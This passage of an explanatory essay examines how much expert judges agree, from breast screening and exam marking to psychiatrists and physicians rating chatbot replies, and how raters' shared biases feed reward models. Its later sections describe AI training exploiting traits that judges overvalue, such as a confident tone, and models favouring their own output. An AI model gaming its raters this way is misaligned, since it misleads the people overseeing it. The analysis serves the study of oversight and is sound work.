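| Grant reviewers | Weak among good applications | Years later, and never for rejected applications | ICC of 0.34 for one reviewer, and scores that barely predict citations among funded grants |
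| Psychiatrists and other clinicians making diagnoses | Stronger for some disorders than others | They see how patients fare, but no test confirms most diagnoses | Kappa of 0.78 for dementia and 0.28 for major depression |

The two middle columns are rough judgments, and anyone who knows the results will be tempted to fill them in to match, so the table can illustrate the theory but not test it.

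Exam marking also shows a limit of the theory, because the theory concerns accuracy more than reliability. A detailed mark scheme can make examiners agree even if nobody finds out whether the marks were right. Seed items give quick feedback, but they teach examiners to mark like the senior examiners and to repeat any mistakes the senior examiners share.

### Experience and confidence

Years of practice cannot produce skill if the conditions are missing. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasting, in which highly educated and experienced experts predicted distant events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Experience also made little difference among the federal judges of 1974, whose sentences varied about as widely even among those with more than five years on the bench, and among the doctors in 19 countries who diagnosed written cases.

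Confidence is not much better as a guide. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew how each would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as certain about the next candidate. Kahneman and Klein explain that people feel confident when their information fits together, even if it is poor. Weak clues that repeat one another fit together very well. The radiologists who counted the AI's evidence twice made a related mistake.

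An expert's confidence is a limited guide to reliability. The psychiatrists in the 1962 study agreed more often when both felt certain, though far from always. An employer could reasonably get a second opinion when an expert is unsure, but an expert's certainty is a poor reason to skip one.

### How much extra judges can help

If one judge is unreliable, the obvious remedy is to ask several. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts large gains from averaging, but it assumes independent errors, and judges often make the same mistakes. Suppose each of n judges has errors with variance v, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r. The variance of the total error is then n variances of v plus n(n − 1) covariances of r × v. Averaging divides the total by n, which divides its variance by n²:

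error variance of the average = [n × v + n(n − 1) × r × v] / n² = v × [r + (1 − r)/n]

The table gives the result as a percentage of one judge's error variance.

| Judges | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| 3 | 33% | 53% | 73% |
| 10 | 10% | 37% | 64% |
| No limit | 0% | 30% | 60% |

If judges' errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging three judges leaves 53% of a single judge's error variance, and adding more judges cannot reduce it below 30%. Even an unlimited panel is therefore only as accurate as about 3.3 independent judges.

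Agreement between judges does not reveal the errors they share. Suppose the true quality of essays has a variance of 1, each judge's errors also have a variance of 1, and the correlation between judges' errors, r, is 0.3. Two judges' marks will have a correlation of 1.3/2 = 0.65, and by the Spearman–Brown formula the average of ten judges has a reliability of 0.95. But true quality accounts for only 1/1.37, or 73%, of the variance in that average. Most of the rest is shared error, which raises the reliability coefficient just as true quality does.

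### Why judges make the same mistakes

Judges who trained together may share habits, as American psychiatrists did when they diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than British psychiatrists. Judges may also share information, as when clinicians rated a recording of a colleague's interview instead of conducting their own.

Breast screening shows how strongly judges' verdicts can correlate when they share the same information. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 401,682 women in England whose mammograms two people had read without seeing each other's decisions. Among the women who had been screened before, 5,577 had a cancer diagnosed at that screen, at the next one or in between. The first reader cleared 50% of these women and the second cleared 48%. Both readers cleared 2,464 of them, compared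 with the roughly 1,344 expected if their decisions had been independent, which implies a correlation of about 0.80 between their misses.

That figure overstates how often readers overlook the same visible tumour. Nearly half of the cancers were found only after the screen, and some of those would have been too small to see or not yet there. But a second reader, however careful, can't help a woman with such a cancer, because both readers look at the same film.

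Judges also influence each other directly. In many English breast screening centres, the second reader can see what the first decided. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues estimated in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (2021) that when the first reader recalled a woman at her first screen, the second agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% of the time if they could not. Seeing that the first reader had cleared a woman had no such effect, perhaps because readers clear nearly everyone and so learn little from one more clearance.

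The five-point difference matters because centres normally send only disagreements to a third reader or a group. If the second reader goes along with a mistaken recall, it normally gets no further check. But centres chose whether to hide the first decision, and they may have differed in other ways. Cooper and colleagues found no clear effect on the number of cancers detected.

### Two readers for every mammogram

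Double reading is useful despite these shared errors. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) reports a year of results from 33 English centres, which screened 805,206 women and sent disagreements to arbitration.

| Who decides | Women recalled |
|---|---|
| First reader alone | 4.76% |
| Either reader | 6.19% |
| Both readers, with arbitration | 4.08% |

The second reader alone spotted 627 of the 7,055 cancers found (8.9%). The programme therefore found more cancers than a single reader would have, while recalling about 5,400 fewer women. Arbitration may have dismissed a few cancers that the first reader had spotted, which would make the net gain smaller.

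For every 1,284 women, the second reader found only one cancer that the first had missed, but reading a mammogram is quick. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) give an average of 33 to 48 seconds per reading, so 1,284 extra readings take 12 to 17 hours, plus the time for arbitration. The value of finding the extra cancers is harder to judge. They were smaller and more often confined to the milk ducts, so finding them early may have saved some women from serious illness and led others to have treatment they never needed.

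How the two verdicts are combined matters as much as having a second reader. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, the second radiologist's recalls were simply added to the first's. Across 99,013 screens, this found 82 more cancers and caused 530 more false alarms, or more than six per extra cancer. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2020), in *Double reading in breast cancer screening*, distinguish programmes where either reader can recall a woman from those that resolve disagreements first.

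The European Commission's expert panel recommends double reading of mammograms, but only conditionally. Most of its evidence came from older film mammograms, and its two analyses gave conflicting results on whether false alarms rise or fall. The panel noted that double reading helps more when the readers are less experienced, so practice seems to improve this skill. Of the panel's 20 voting members, ten called the benefits small, nine called them moderate and one abstained.

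### Second markers and second pathologists

In the earlier example of an exam with grades 6 marks wide and a marking error of 3 marks, 61% of students got the right grade. If two examiners marked every script and the board averaged their marks, 72% would get the right grade if the examiners' errors were independent, and 68% if the errors had a correlation of 0.3. The board would pay for twice as much marking, and about 30% of students would still get the wrong grade.

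Averaging several ordinary examiners' marks can also work as well as relying on a senior examiner. In one English exam board's essay-based and other less structured subjects, the average mark from at least five ordinary examiners had a mean correlation of 0.77 with students' results in their other exams, compared with 0.74 for the definitive mark set by senior examiners. In science and mathematics the two correlations were almost equal. A single ordinary examiner's mark did worse than the definitive mark, the average of two did nearly as well, and the average of three did better. Other exam results are an imperfect standard, because examiners who all favour fluent writing would reward a skill that helps students in most subjects.

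Second opinions in pathology present a different difficulty. Suppose three pathologists read each breast biopsy independently and the majority decides. If each gives the reference panel's diagnosis for 96% of invasive cancers and 48% of atypia, the majority will be right, by the panel's standard, this often:

invasive cancer: 0.96³ + 3 × 0.96² × 0.04 = 99.5%

atypia: 0.48³ + 3 × 0.48² × 0.52 = 47%

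Voting improves results when each judge is right more than half the time and makes them slightly worse otherwise. So three opinions nearly eliminate the few errors about invasive cancer but do not reduce errors about atypia. Real slides vary in difficulty, so a vote would help with the clearer cases of atypia and do harm with the hardest ones.

A second opinion on atypia would still help the patient's doctor see when the diagnosis is uncertain. Under the same assumptions, two pathologists would disagree on half of these slides about whether atypia was present. For those slides, the hospital would have to pay for a third opinion or settle the disagreement some other way.

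### Averaging, discussion and adjudication

Averaging or voting requires no meeting and keeps the judges independent, but it can override a correct minority, as when only one of three retina specialists notices a tiny lesion.

A judge who is right but outnumbered can persuade the others in discussion by pointing to the evidence, which is easier for retina specialists than for grant reviewers. But once the judges have talked, their scores are no longer independent opinions.

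Adjudication by a third person takes less work because it is needed only when the first two disagree. It worked well in English breast screening, and the European Commission found no difference in accuracy between arbitration by a third reader and consensus between the original two. But nobody re-examines a mistake on which the first two agree, and the adjudicator can reject a correct verdict. *Screening-detected breast cancers*, which covers more than a million screenings, reports that readers meeting to reach consensus dismissed 40,312 disputed cases, sparing tens of thousands of women further tests. Only 117 of these cases, about one in 345, involved cancers that appeared before the next screen.

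The same risk arises when one of the first two readers is an AI system. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 22 readers arbitrated 8,732 cases from a sample of 50,000 women. They corrected many of the AI system's false alarms but also overruled it on some women whose cancers were found later. An arbiter is harder to persuade when the AI system cannot explain what it detected.

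Whether judges should discuss a case or average their verdicts therefore depends on what they disagree about. If one of them may have overlooked a lesion or a faulty calculation, they should discuss it, because the others can check. If they have seen the same things but differ in how harshly they judge or how much weight they give each quality, averaging is probably better, since discussion may only replace several opinions with the most persuasive judge's. An organisation that records every verdict before anyone talks can still use either method.

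## How far experts agree when they rate AI output

AI developers collect too many ratings to discuss each one, so they mostly pool them. In the best-known method, a person reads two replies to the same question and picks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to fit a reward model, a program that gives any reply a score, adjusting it until the replies people preferred tend to score higher. The AI system then answers new questions, and training makes it more likely to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

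The scores usually follow the same formula as comparative judgment of essays, so two replies get the same score if raters split evenly between them. The reward model therefore scores the replies equally both when nobody can tell them apart and when half the raters strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other.

People who rate AI output often disagree. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI reported that researchers comparing two summaries agreed 73% of the time. Long Ouyang and colleagues, also at OpenAI, found about the same rate among the contractors they hired for *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). At Anthropic, Yuntao Bai and colleagues (2022) reported about 63% agreement between their researchers and the crowdworkers who supplied the ratings. Two people choosing at random would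 agree half the time. Few of these raters were specialists in the subjects they read about, so experts might have agreed more.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested specialists in a field where a bad reply can lead to a death. They wrote messages that people with mental health problems might send to a chatbot, and varied how severe the problem was and how openly the writer described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 of them. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes discussing the rating scales and practising on examples. Each then rated all 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which system had written them.

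The ICC for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.09 for boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply acknowledged the limits of a chatbot, to 0.30 for active listening. Restricted range may partly explain these results. The psychiatrists differed from one another by fewer points when rating how much harm a reply could do than when rating its empathy, yet the ICC for harm was slightly lower, as would happen if most replies seemed about equally safe.

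Jafari and colleagues report the most disagreement on suicide and self-harm. The average deviation between ratings was 0.598 points for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, though it was marginally higher, at 0.602, for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations. It was 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for replies that risked punishing behaviour related to ADHD. The gap between suicide and ADHD was 0.14 points (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.26). These categories rank near the top and at the very bottom of a list of ten, where chance alone would produce some gap, so this is only suggestive evidence that experts disagree most about the most dangerous cases.

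In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Psychiatrist A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. B asked whether it would encourage the person to seek help, since someone who receives a cold reply may close the chat. C focused on the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot cannot know. C also gave high marks for boundaries only if the reply explicitly said that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few replies did, and C gave 332 of the 360 a score of 2. A was satisfied on boundaries if a reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

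Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement came from coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies rather than error. The interviews make this plausible, particularly for boundaries. But each philosophy had only one representative, so the study cannot distinguish a school of thought from one person's habits. It also cannot measure occasion noise, because nobody rated the same reply twice.

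The paper is also inconsistent about the harm scales. In the methods section, 5 is the best score on every factor, but in the results, a high harm score means greater danger. C's harm scores averaged more than 4.7. Jafari and colleagues portray C as finding the replies extremely harmful, which is correct only if high scores mean danger. If they mean safety, C thought the replies nearly harmless and merely wanted clearer disclaimers.

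### Whether more raters would help

Jafari and colleagues also claim that neither averaging nor a larger pool of raters can resolve the disagreement, but their own figures show that averaging improves reliability considerably. The last column below extends those figures with the Spearman–Brown formula.

| Factor | ICC, one psychiatrist | Average of three | Average of ten (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
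| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.81 |

Averages from ten psychiatrists would be fairly stable on most factors if the other seven differed from one another about as much as these three did, but three people are too few to tell whether they would.

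The better argument against pooling is that even a stable average may represent nobody's opinion. Suppose half of all psychiatrists think a chatbot must say that it is not a professional and half think it need not. Asking a thousand of them would measure the average precisely but would not settle the question. Still, training on that average need not produce incoherent behaviour. A did not insist on an explicit reminder, but nothing in A's quoted remarks suggests that A would have marked a reply down for including one, so such a reply might have pleased both A and C.

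On boundaries, Krippendorff's alpha was −0.20, which Jafari and colleagues interpret as raters scoring low where others scored high. A difference in severity can also produce a negative alpha. If one psychiatrist gives three replies 4, 4 and 5 and another gives them 2, 2 and 3, they rank the replies identically, yet alpha is −0.36 and the ICC is 0.14. The psychiatrists in the study did differ in severity on this factor, with A averaging 3.8 and C averaging 2.1. The study's ICC for boundaries was also slightly positive, so their rankings were weakly similar after accounting for severity.

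Subtracting each rater's severity would not fix these ratings, because someone who gives 92% of replies the same score provides little information about which are better. A developer could instead decide whether a chatbot must give the reminder and write that decision into the scale. This would override some raters' professional views, as a legislature does when it ranks the aims of sentencing, but the raters would then apply the same rule.

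The invented messages probably added to the disagreement. A psychiatrist normally knows a patient's age, history and home life, but these three saw only one message and one reply. B had to picture the recipient and said, "I might imagine a different person than you do."

### Physicians and HealthBench

Data from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well AI systems answer health questions, show whether missing information matters. Physicians read a conversation and a reply, then decide whether the reply meets a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts, by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Typically two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of them.

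Physicians found the criterion met 77% of the time, so two of them would agree by chance on 0.77² + 0.23² = 65% of cases. If exactly two physicians rated each case, their observed agreement of 77.5% would give a kappa of (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646), or about 0.36.

When a conversation lacked necessary context or was ambiguously worded, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as when nothing was uncertain. When the only uncertainty was that medicine has no clear answer, disagreement was no more likely than usual (odds ratio 1.01). This suggests that experts would agree somewhat more if conversations were fuller. The gain might be small, since missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and these were mostly questions of general medicine, which may divide doctors less than views about therapy do.

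Borgohain and Mariathas also divided the variance of the verdicts. Differences in physicians' severity accounted for 2.4% and differences between criteria for 15.8%. They attribute the remaining 81.8% to pattern and occasion noise, but this is an overestimate because their model has no term for the reply being judged. Some replies meet a criterion and others do not, and the model counts that difference as noise even when physicians agree about it. A kappa of 0.36 implies that physicians judging the same case share about 36% of the variance. Criteria account for 15.8 points of this, which leaves about 20 for differences between cases. Subtracting those 20 points from the 81.8 leaves about 62 points of noise.

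That is still more than 25 times the level noise. The psychiatrists, by contrast, differed greatly in severity. This may be partly because each rater using a five-point scale has to decide what deserves a 3, while a yes-or-no criterion leaves less room to be harsh or generous.

*HealthBench* reports 55% to 75% agreement between physicians, presumably calculated differently, and the same range between physicians and a model acting as grader. A model that matches experts this well may share their mistakes, as with essays. *HealthBench Professional*, a successor based on clinicians' conversations with ChatGPT, scores replies against criteria that three or more physicians wrote and adjudicated. Each case therefore has a single set of criteria, though another group of physicians might have agreed on different ones. *InclusionMed* (2026), which includes the 525 *HealthBench Professional* cases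 in a wider test, reports scores adjusted for length because long answers can sway automated graders.

### Professionals comparing finished work

For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI recruited experienced people from 44 occupations to set tasks from their own work, which took a professional seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, others in the same occupation compared a human's finished work with an AI system's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour, whereas judging a chatbot's reply takes minutes. The blinding was imperfect, since Grok, for example, sometimes referred to itself by name.

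Two human graders agreed 70.8% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with a human 65.7% of the time. These are not ordinary percentages, because of how OpenAI treated ties. A grader's verdict counts as 1 for preferring the AI's work, 0 for preferring the human's and 0.5 for a tie, and

agreement = 1 − the difference between the two scores

If one grader prefers the AI's work and another calls a tie, they count as half in agreement. Two graders who chose at random among the three verdicts would score 56% on agreement. If they never called ties and each preferred the human's work 80% of the time, they would score 68% even if their choices were unrelated.

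The 70.8% agreement could therefore be well above chance for a strong AI system and barely above it for a weak one that nearly always loses. Agreement was highest for the weaker systems. Krippendorff's alpha would have shown how much of the agreement was due to chance. Patwardhan and colleagues consider alpha and kappa less suitable for scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, but alpha can handle ordered scales.

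The automated grader's five-point shortfall is also larger relative to agreement above chance. If chance agreement is 56%, two people exceed it by about 15 points, while the grader and a person exceed it by about 10. The grader was built on GPT-5 and agreed with people less about the work of OpenAI's stronger models, possibly because models tend to rate their own output more highly.

GDPval's main purpose is to compare AI systems, and disagreement over single items matters less for that purpose. Each system received nine comparisons on each of the 220 tasks, so errors in opposite directions largely cancel, but a preference that graders share would not. Claude Opus 4.1, which came first, did especially well on formatting and layout, while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy. If graders overvalued formatting and layout, adding more graders would have produced the same ranking with greater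 confidence.

### Authors grading an AI's version of their paper

Someone who has spent months on a research question should be an unusually good judge of another attempt at it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, with six days and $3,000 of credit for using the model. Researchers who had written the original submissions then reviewed the agents' papers as conference submissions. They confidently rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

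Each paper received a single set of scores, so the study cannot show whether two such experts would agree. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Neither factor is likely to explain the whole result, because both papers broke the conference's nine-page limit, which would have ruled them out before review, and the reviewers complained of specific faults such as hand-picked data and conclusions that did not follow.

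The agents had also sent drafts to AI reviewers. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, but the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. Its final reviews raised many of the faults the human experts found, but listed fatal faults alongside trivial ones. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reviewer who rejects two bad papers may reject everything. Both this test and the training trial, in which every paper deserved rejection, needed to include a good paper.

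### Reviews that people liked

AAAI, a large AI conference, gave each of 22,977 submissions one AI review, labelled as such, alongside the human ones (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). Authors, reviewers and chairs could then fill in a questionnaire about any review, human or AI, with answers from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Across the 5,834 responses, the AI reviews were rated higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria.

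| Statement about the review | AI average minus human average |
|---|---|
| Identifies technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raises points not considered before | +0.61 |
| Suggests improvements to the presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggests improvements to the research design | +0.49 |
| Is thorough | +0.48 |
| Makes wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 worse |
| Contains technical errors | 0.22 worse |
| Overemphasises minor issues | 0.38 worse |

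Answering was voluntary, and the mix of respondents differed between the two kinds of review. Authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but 29% of those about AI reviews. An author whose paper has just been rejected may resent the people responsible, whereas the AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations. Reviewers and chairs also preferred the AI reviews, though by less, so the different mix of respondents may have enlarged the difference in ratings but did not create it.

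Even a representative survey would have measured how satisfied readers were with the reviews, not how accurate the reviews were. Readers can mistake a false criticism for a real error if they don't check it, and they can't mark a review down for missing an error they missed themselves. Similarly, the BMJ reviewers who took a day's training expected it to improve their reviews more than the tests with planted errors showed it did. At AAAI, 49.4% of the reviewers and chairs who answered thought the AI review had missed something a person would probably have caught, and only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper.

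Biswas and colleagues tested accuracy separately with 783 planted errors, of which the system found 64%, but no human reviewers took that test.

### Models that agree with one another

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *APRES*, tested whether AI reviewers would be more consistent than the NeurIPS committees. They had each of four models, OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, compare pairs of papers with the help of AI-written reviews. They turned the results into a ranking, using a rating system like the one used in chess, and treated the top quarter of papers as accepted. They then counted how often two models, or two runs of one model, made different decisions about a paper.

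Consistency depended heavily on which models made up the committees. Models from the same company disagreed less often than the human committees, which had split on 23% and 25.9% of papers. Many pairs from different companies also disagreed less often than the human committees, but some disagreed more often than a random baseline. Two committees that each accept a random quarter of papers would disagree on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5% of them.

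Part of the models' advantage comes from the study design. Zhao and colleagues allowed up to 20,000 comparisons among about 2,670 test papers, or about 15 for each paper, while a NeurIPS committee had three or four reviewers. They also used different papers from the human experiments, and agreement would have been easier if theirs varied more in quality.

Related models probably also make related mistakes, since they share training data and methods. Two runs of one model are more like one reviewer reading a paper twice than like two independent committees. The models' rankings matched conference decisions fairly well, which is some evidence of accuracy. However, the papers and many of the decisions had been public for some time and could have been in the models' training data.

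### Why the figures cannot be ranked

The agreement figures in this table use different scales. For example, HealthBench's 77.5% and its kappa of 0.36 describe the same verdicts. An ICC also depends on how much the rated items differ, so the psychiatrists' 0.30 does not mean they were less careful than GDPval's graders. The row for models gives disagreement, so lower is better.

| Task | Raters | Measure | Result | Expected by chance |
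|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two summaries or replies, 2020–2022 | Researchers, contractors and crowdworkers | Same choice | 63% to 73% | 50% |
| Chatbot replies on mental health (Jafari and colleagues) | Three psychiatrists | ICC for one rater | 0.09 to 0.30 | 0 |
| Health replies against written criteria (Borgohain and Mariathas) | 186 physicians, usually two per case | Cases without disagreement | 77.5% (kappa about 0.36) | 65% (kappa of 0) |
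| Finished professional work (Patwardhan and colleagues) | Professionals from 44 occupations | Agreement, with half credit for a tie against a win | 70.8% | 56% to 68% in simple examples |
| Research papers (Zhao and colleagues) | Four AI models | Different decisions on a paper | Below the human 23% within a company, near or above chance for some other pairs | 37.5% |

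## Which findings apply to people supervising AI

Some causes of disagreement among radiologists may also apply to people supervising AI, although a kappa from a mammography study can't be used to predict how often people will agree about chatbot replies. Radiologists disagree partly because each one requires a different amount of suspicion before flagging a mammogram. People who flag dangerous AI output will disagree for the same reason unless someone gives them a common threshold. Radiologists also disagree because some tumours are hard to see on film, but this has little bearing on text.

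Jafari and colleagues argue that clinicians who know a psychiatric patient's history still disagree about diagnosis and risk, so nobody should expect them to agree about an isolated chatbot reply. They also note that existing guidelines on risk are meant for clinicians who follow a patient over time and do not translate directly to rating one turn of a conversation. Psychiatry's remedies for disagreement may therefore not work for judging AI output.

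### Causes that are still present

Pattern noise is the safest finding to apply to supervising AI. It arises whenever judges weigh several qualities differently, and a chatbot's reply has several qualities to weigh. Researchers have tested this directly. The three psychiatrists had different priorities, and among the HealthBench physicians, pattern and occasion noise together were much larger than differences in severity. A developer who corrects only for severity may therefore leave most of the noise in place.

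Choices among the best items are unstable because the differences between good items are small compared with the noise in judgments. AI developers often create this situation by comparing replies from one system or from two successive versions of it. The two NeurIPS committees of 2021 had only three orals and spotlights in common, which suggests that two raters who each pick the best few of a hundred good replies will probably have a similarly small overlap. The closest test of this inference is GDPval, where graders agreed less about the work of stronger systems, though the way OpenAI calculated agreement may explain part of this.

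Reviewers miss omissions because nothing on the page draws attention to what is absent. A chatbot's medical advice can be correct in every sentence and still lack a crucial warning. A second AI system may not catch the omission, since all the systems Litvak tested missed the same seven deletions. Litvak also cites AbsenceBench, a test in which models did badly at identifying text removed from a document, even when they had the original. The claim that people who rate AI output share this weakness is an inference from how reading works.

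When judges make the same errors, people mistake their agreement for accuracy. Raters of AI output can easily make the same errors, because they often follow the same written instructions and because fluent, confident replies impress most readers. A developer who discards every item on which raters disagree is relying on agreement, as the NeurIPS area chairs did, and will keep the items that all the raters misjudged in the same way.

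Judges also develop little skill when they never see outcomes. Someone who rates a reply to a person in distress does not learn what that person did next, and the consequences may take months or years to appear. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide risk only marginally better than chance. Rating thousands of replies may make people more consistent, but it is unlikely to teach them which replies do harm. Programmers who rate code can learn more from experience because they can run the code and see at once whether it works.

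The success of statistical formulas applies less well to supervising AI. Burgess's count of parole factors could beat psychiatrists because researchers knew which prisoners had succeeded on parole. Most AI output has no such recorded outcome. A reward model is also a formula, but developers fit it to raters' choices, so it resembles Goldberg's models of clinicians. It can remove the raters' inconsistency, but it will still overvalue whatever they all overvalue.

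### What training does to a shared bias

Students and applicants learn what their examiners and panels like, but they get only a few attempts. An AI system gets many thousands of attempts in training, so even a small error that its judges share can become important.

Suppose people judge replies like this:

score = quality + 0.3 × trait + noise

Suppose judges overvalue a trait such as a confident tone, so that each score is the reply's quality plus 0.3 times the trait plus the judge's own noise. Suppose also that in ordinary replies these three are unrelated and have the same standard deviation. One judge's scores then have a correlation of 1/√(1 + 0.3² + 1) = 0.69 with quality. Averaging the scores of 100 independent judges divides the noise variance by 100 and raises the correlation to 1/√(1 + 0.3² + 0.01) = 0.95, which is excellent by any normal test.

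Now suppose that training maximises the panel's average score. The system cannot have unlimited amounts of both quality and the trait, because more of one eventually means less of the other:

quality² + (trait/4)² ≤ 1

The highest possible quality is 1, which leaves no room for the trait. If u stands for trait/4, the average score is quality + 1.2u, and quality² + u² cannot exceed 1. The maximum lies on the edge of that circle, where u is 1.2 times quality:

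quality = 1/√(1 + 1.2²) = 0.64

trait = 4 × 1.2 × 0.64 = 3.07

| What training maximises | Quality | Trait | Average score from these judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality itself | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| The judges' score | 0.64 | 3.07 | 1.56 |
| The score of judges with half the bias (0.15) | 0.86 | 2.06 | 1.17 |

Quality falls to 64% of what was attainable, while the score is 56% higher than the best possible system would get. More judges would not help, because the average of a million judges would have the same bias. Halving the bias raises quality to 86% of what was attainable.

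The bias does little harm in ordinary replies because the trait varies no more than quality does, so a weight of 0.3 hardly changes the ranking. Training does more damage because it can push the trait much further than quality. If the trait could reach at most 1 instead of 4, quality would fall only to 96%.

Random noise also does harm. A developer who generates many replies and keeps the one with the highest single rating will often keep one that was rated too high by chance. Jafari and colleagues cite simulations in which even low levels of random noise in people's preferences badly degraded reward models. Extra ratings reduce this noise, but once it is small, most of the remaining error comes from the bias that raters share.

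The 64% follows from the numbers chosen and is not an estimate for any real system. Experiments support part of the argument. When Stiennon and colleagues trained a system harder and harder against a reward model, people liked its summaries more at first and then less, even though the reward model predicted further improvement. Because the experiment used human preference as the standard, it exposed errors in the reward model but could not expose errors in human preference itself. To find those, researchers need tasks with an independent right answer.

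Measures that reduce noise can also add bias. Liu and colleagues analyse this for a checklist given to all the reviewers of a paper. The checklist gets reviewers to consider the same points, so their scores vary less, but it may shift all the scores together by drawing attention away from points not on the list. It helps only if it reduces the variance of the panel's average by more than the square of the shift. In an invented example, a checklist cuts the variance of one judge's scores from 1 to 0.6 but shifts every score by 0.3. With that judge alone, the checklist meets the condition, because the variance falls by 0.4 and the square of the shift is only 0.09.

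| Judges | Mean squared error without the checklist | Mean squared error with the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 0.6/3 + 0.09 = 0.29 |
| 30 | 1/30 = 0.03 | 0.6/30 + 0.09 = 0.11 |

A checklist that improves the combined judgment of three judges worsens that of thirty. A conference, which has only a few reviewers per paper, is like the group of three, while a developer who pools thousands of ratings is closer to the group of thirty.

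In a simulation with language models as reviewers, Liu and colleagues' checklists cut the error of three-reviewer committees by 58% on NeurIPS papers and 21% on ICLR papers. In a test with 20 people, the error in ranking papers fell from 0.48 to 0.22. Because nobody can observe a paper's true quality, Liu and colleagues define the right score as the average that all eligible reviewers would give. A prejudice that all reviewers share therefore doesn't count as an error, but an AI trained on their judgments would learn to exploit it.

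### Other reasons AI is harder to judge

An examiner normally knows more than the student, but people who supervise AI may know less than the system about the work they are checking. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an AI model's attempts at ten research problems in mathematics and notes that correctness is "hard to establish without expert review". Specialists can struggle too. A mathematician writing in ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague who tried to read an AI-written solution to one of his favourite problems. The colleague could not tell whether the proof was correct, and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

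Copies of one model also tend to repeat one another's errors. Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times on the same papers, and the repeat runs found no additional planted errors, but pooling different systems did. A developer who uses AI to check AI should therefore gain more from a different model than from another run of the same one. A model's bad habit can also do more harm than a doctor's because it can appear in every similar conversation, not just among one doctor's patients, although the developer may be able to correct it everywhere at once.

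Rare, severe failures can matter more than the average quality of AI output. If one chatbot reply in 10,000 could contribute to a death, a company that has people check 10,000 replies at random still has about a 37% chance of seeing no such reply.

- The sample contains no dangerous reply 37% of the time (0.9999^10,000).
- If the raters recognise only half of the dangerous replies they see, they find none 61% of the time.
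- If they wrongly flag 2% of harmless replies, they raise about 200 false alarms.

The average rating would be almost the same whether or not the sample contained a dangerous reply. Most research on essays and grant proposals measures how much raters usually agree, so it offers little guidance on finding rare dangerous replies. Breast screening is a closer parallel, but cancer is far more common among the women screened than one case in 10,000. Developers can find more failures by deliberately writing risky messages, as Jafari and colleagues did. This method shows what can go wrong, but it doesn't measure how often failures happen in normal use.

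### What makes supervision easier

A developer can have a system answer the same message twenty times, whereas a court cannot sentence twenty slightly different versions of the same offender. A developer can also edit a reply to sound more confident without changing its content, then ask different people to rate each version. If the confident version scores higher, the raters overvalue confidence, and the gap between the scores measures by how much. In the worked example, this would reveal the weight of 0.3 without anyone knowing the true quality of the replies. The method detects only biases that someone has thought to test for.

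Known-answer tests are also easier to arrange, because paid raters, unlike a journal's volunteer reviewers, can agree in advance that some items will be tests. The tests should include sound replies as well as faulty ones, and they should be replaced regularly. Litvak published all 100 planted errors and accepts that they are no longer useful as a test. Litvak also warns that nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble natural ones, so a good score on them does not guarantee good judgment on other items.

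Random assignment takes almost no effort when software distributes the work. A developer could assign all replies at random, send one in twenty to a second rater, and return those same replies to the first rater some weeks later. This adds 10% to the number of ratings and lets the developer estimate level noise, pattern noise and occasion noise separately. Exam boards, courts and hospitals have supplied evidence that each of these methods works. Their value for supervising AI is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because the methods do not depend on the subject being judged.

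### Mathematics with and without machine-checked proofs

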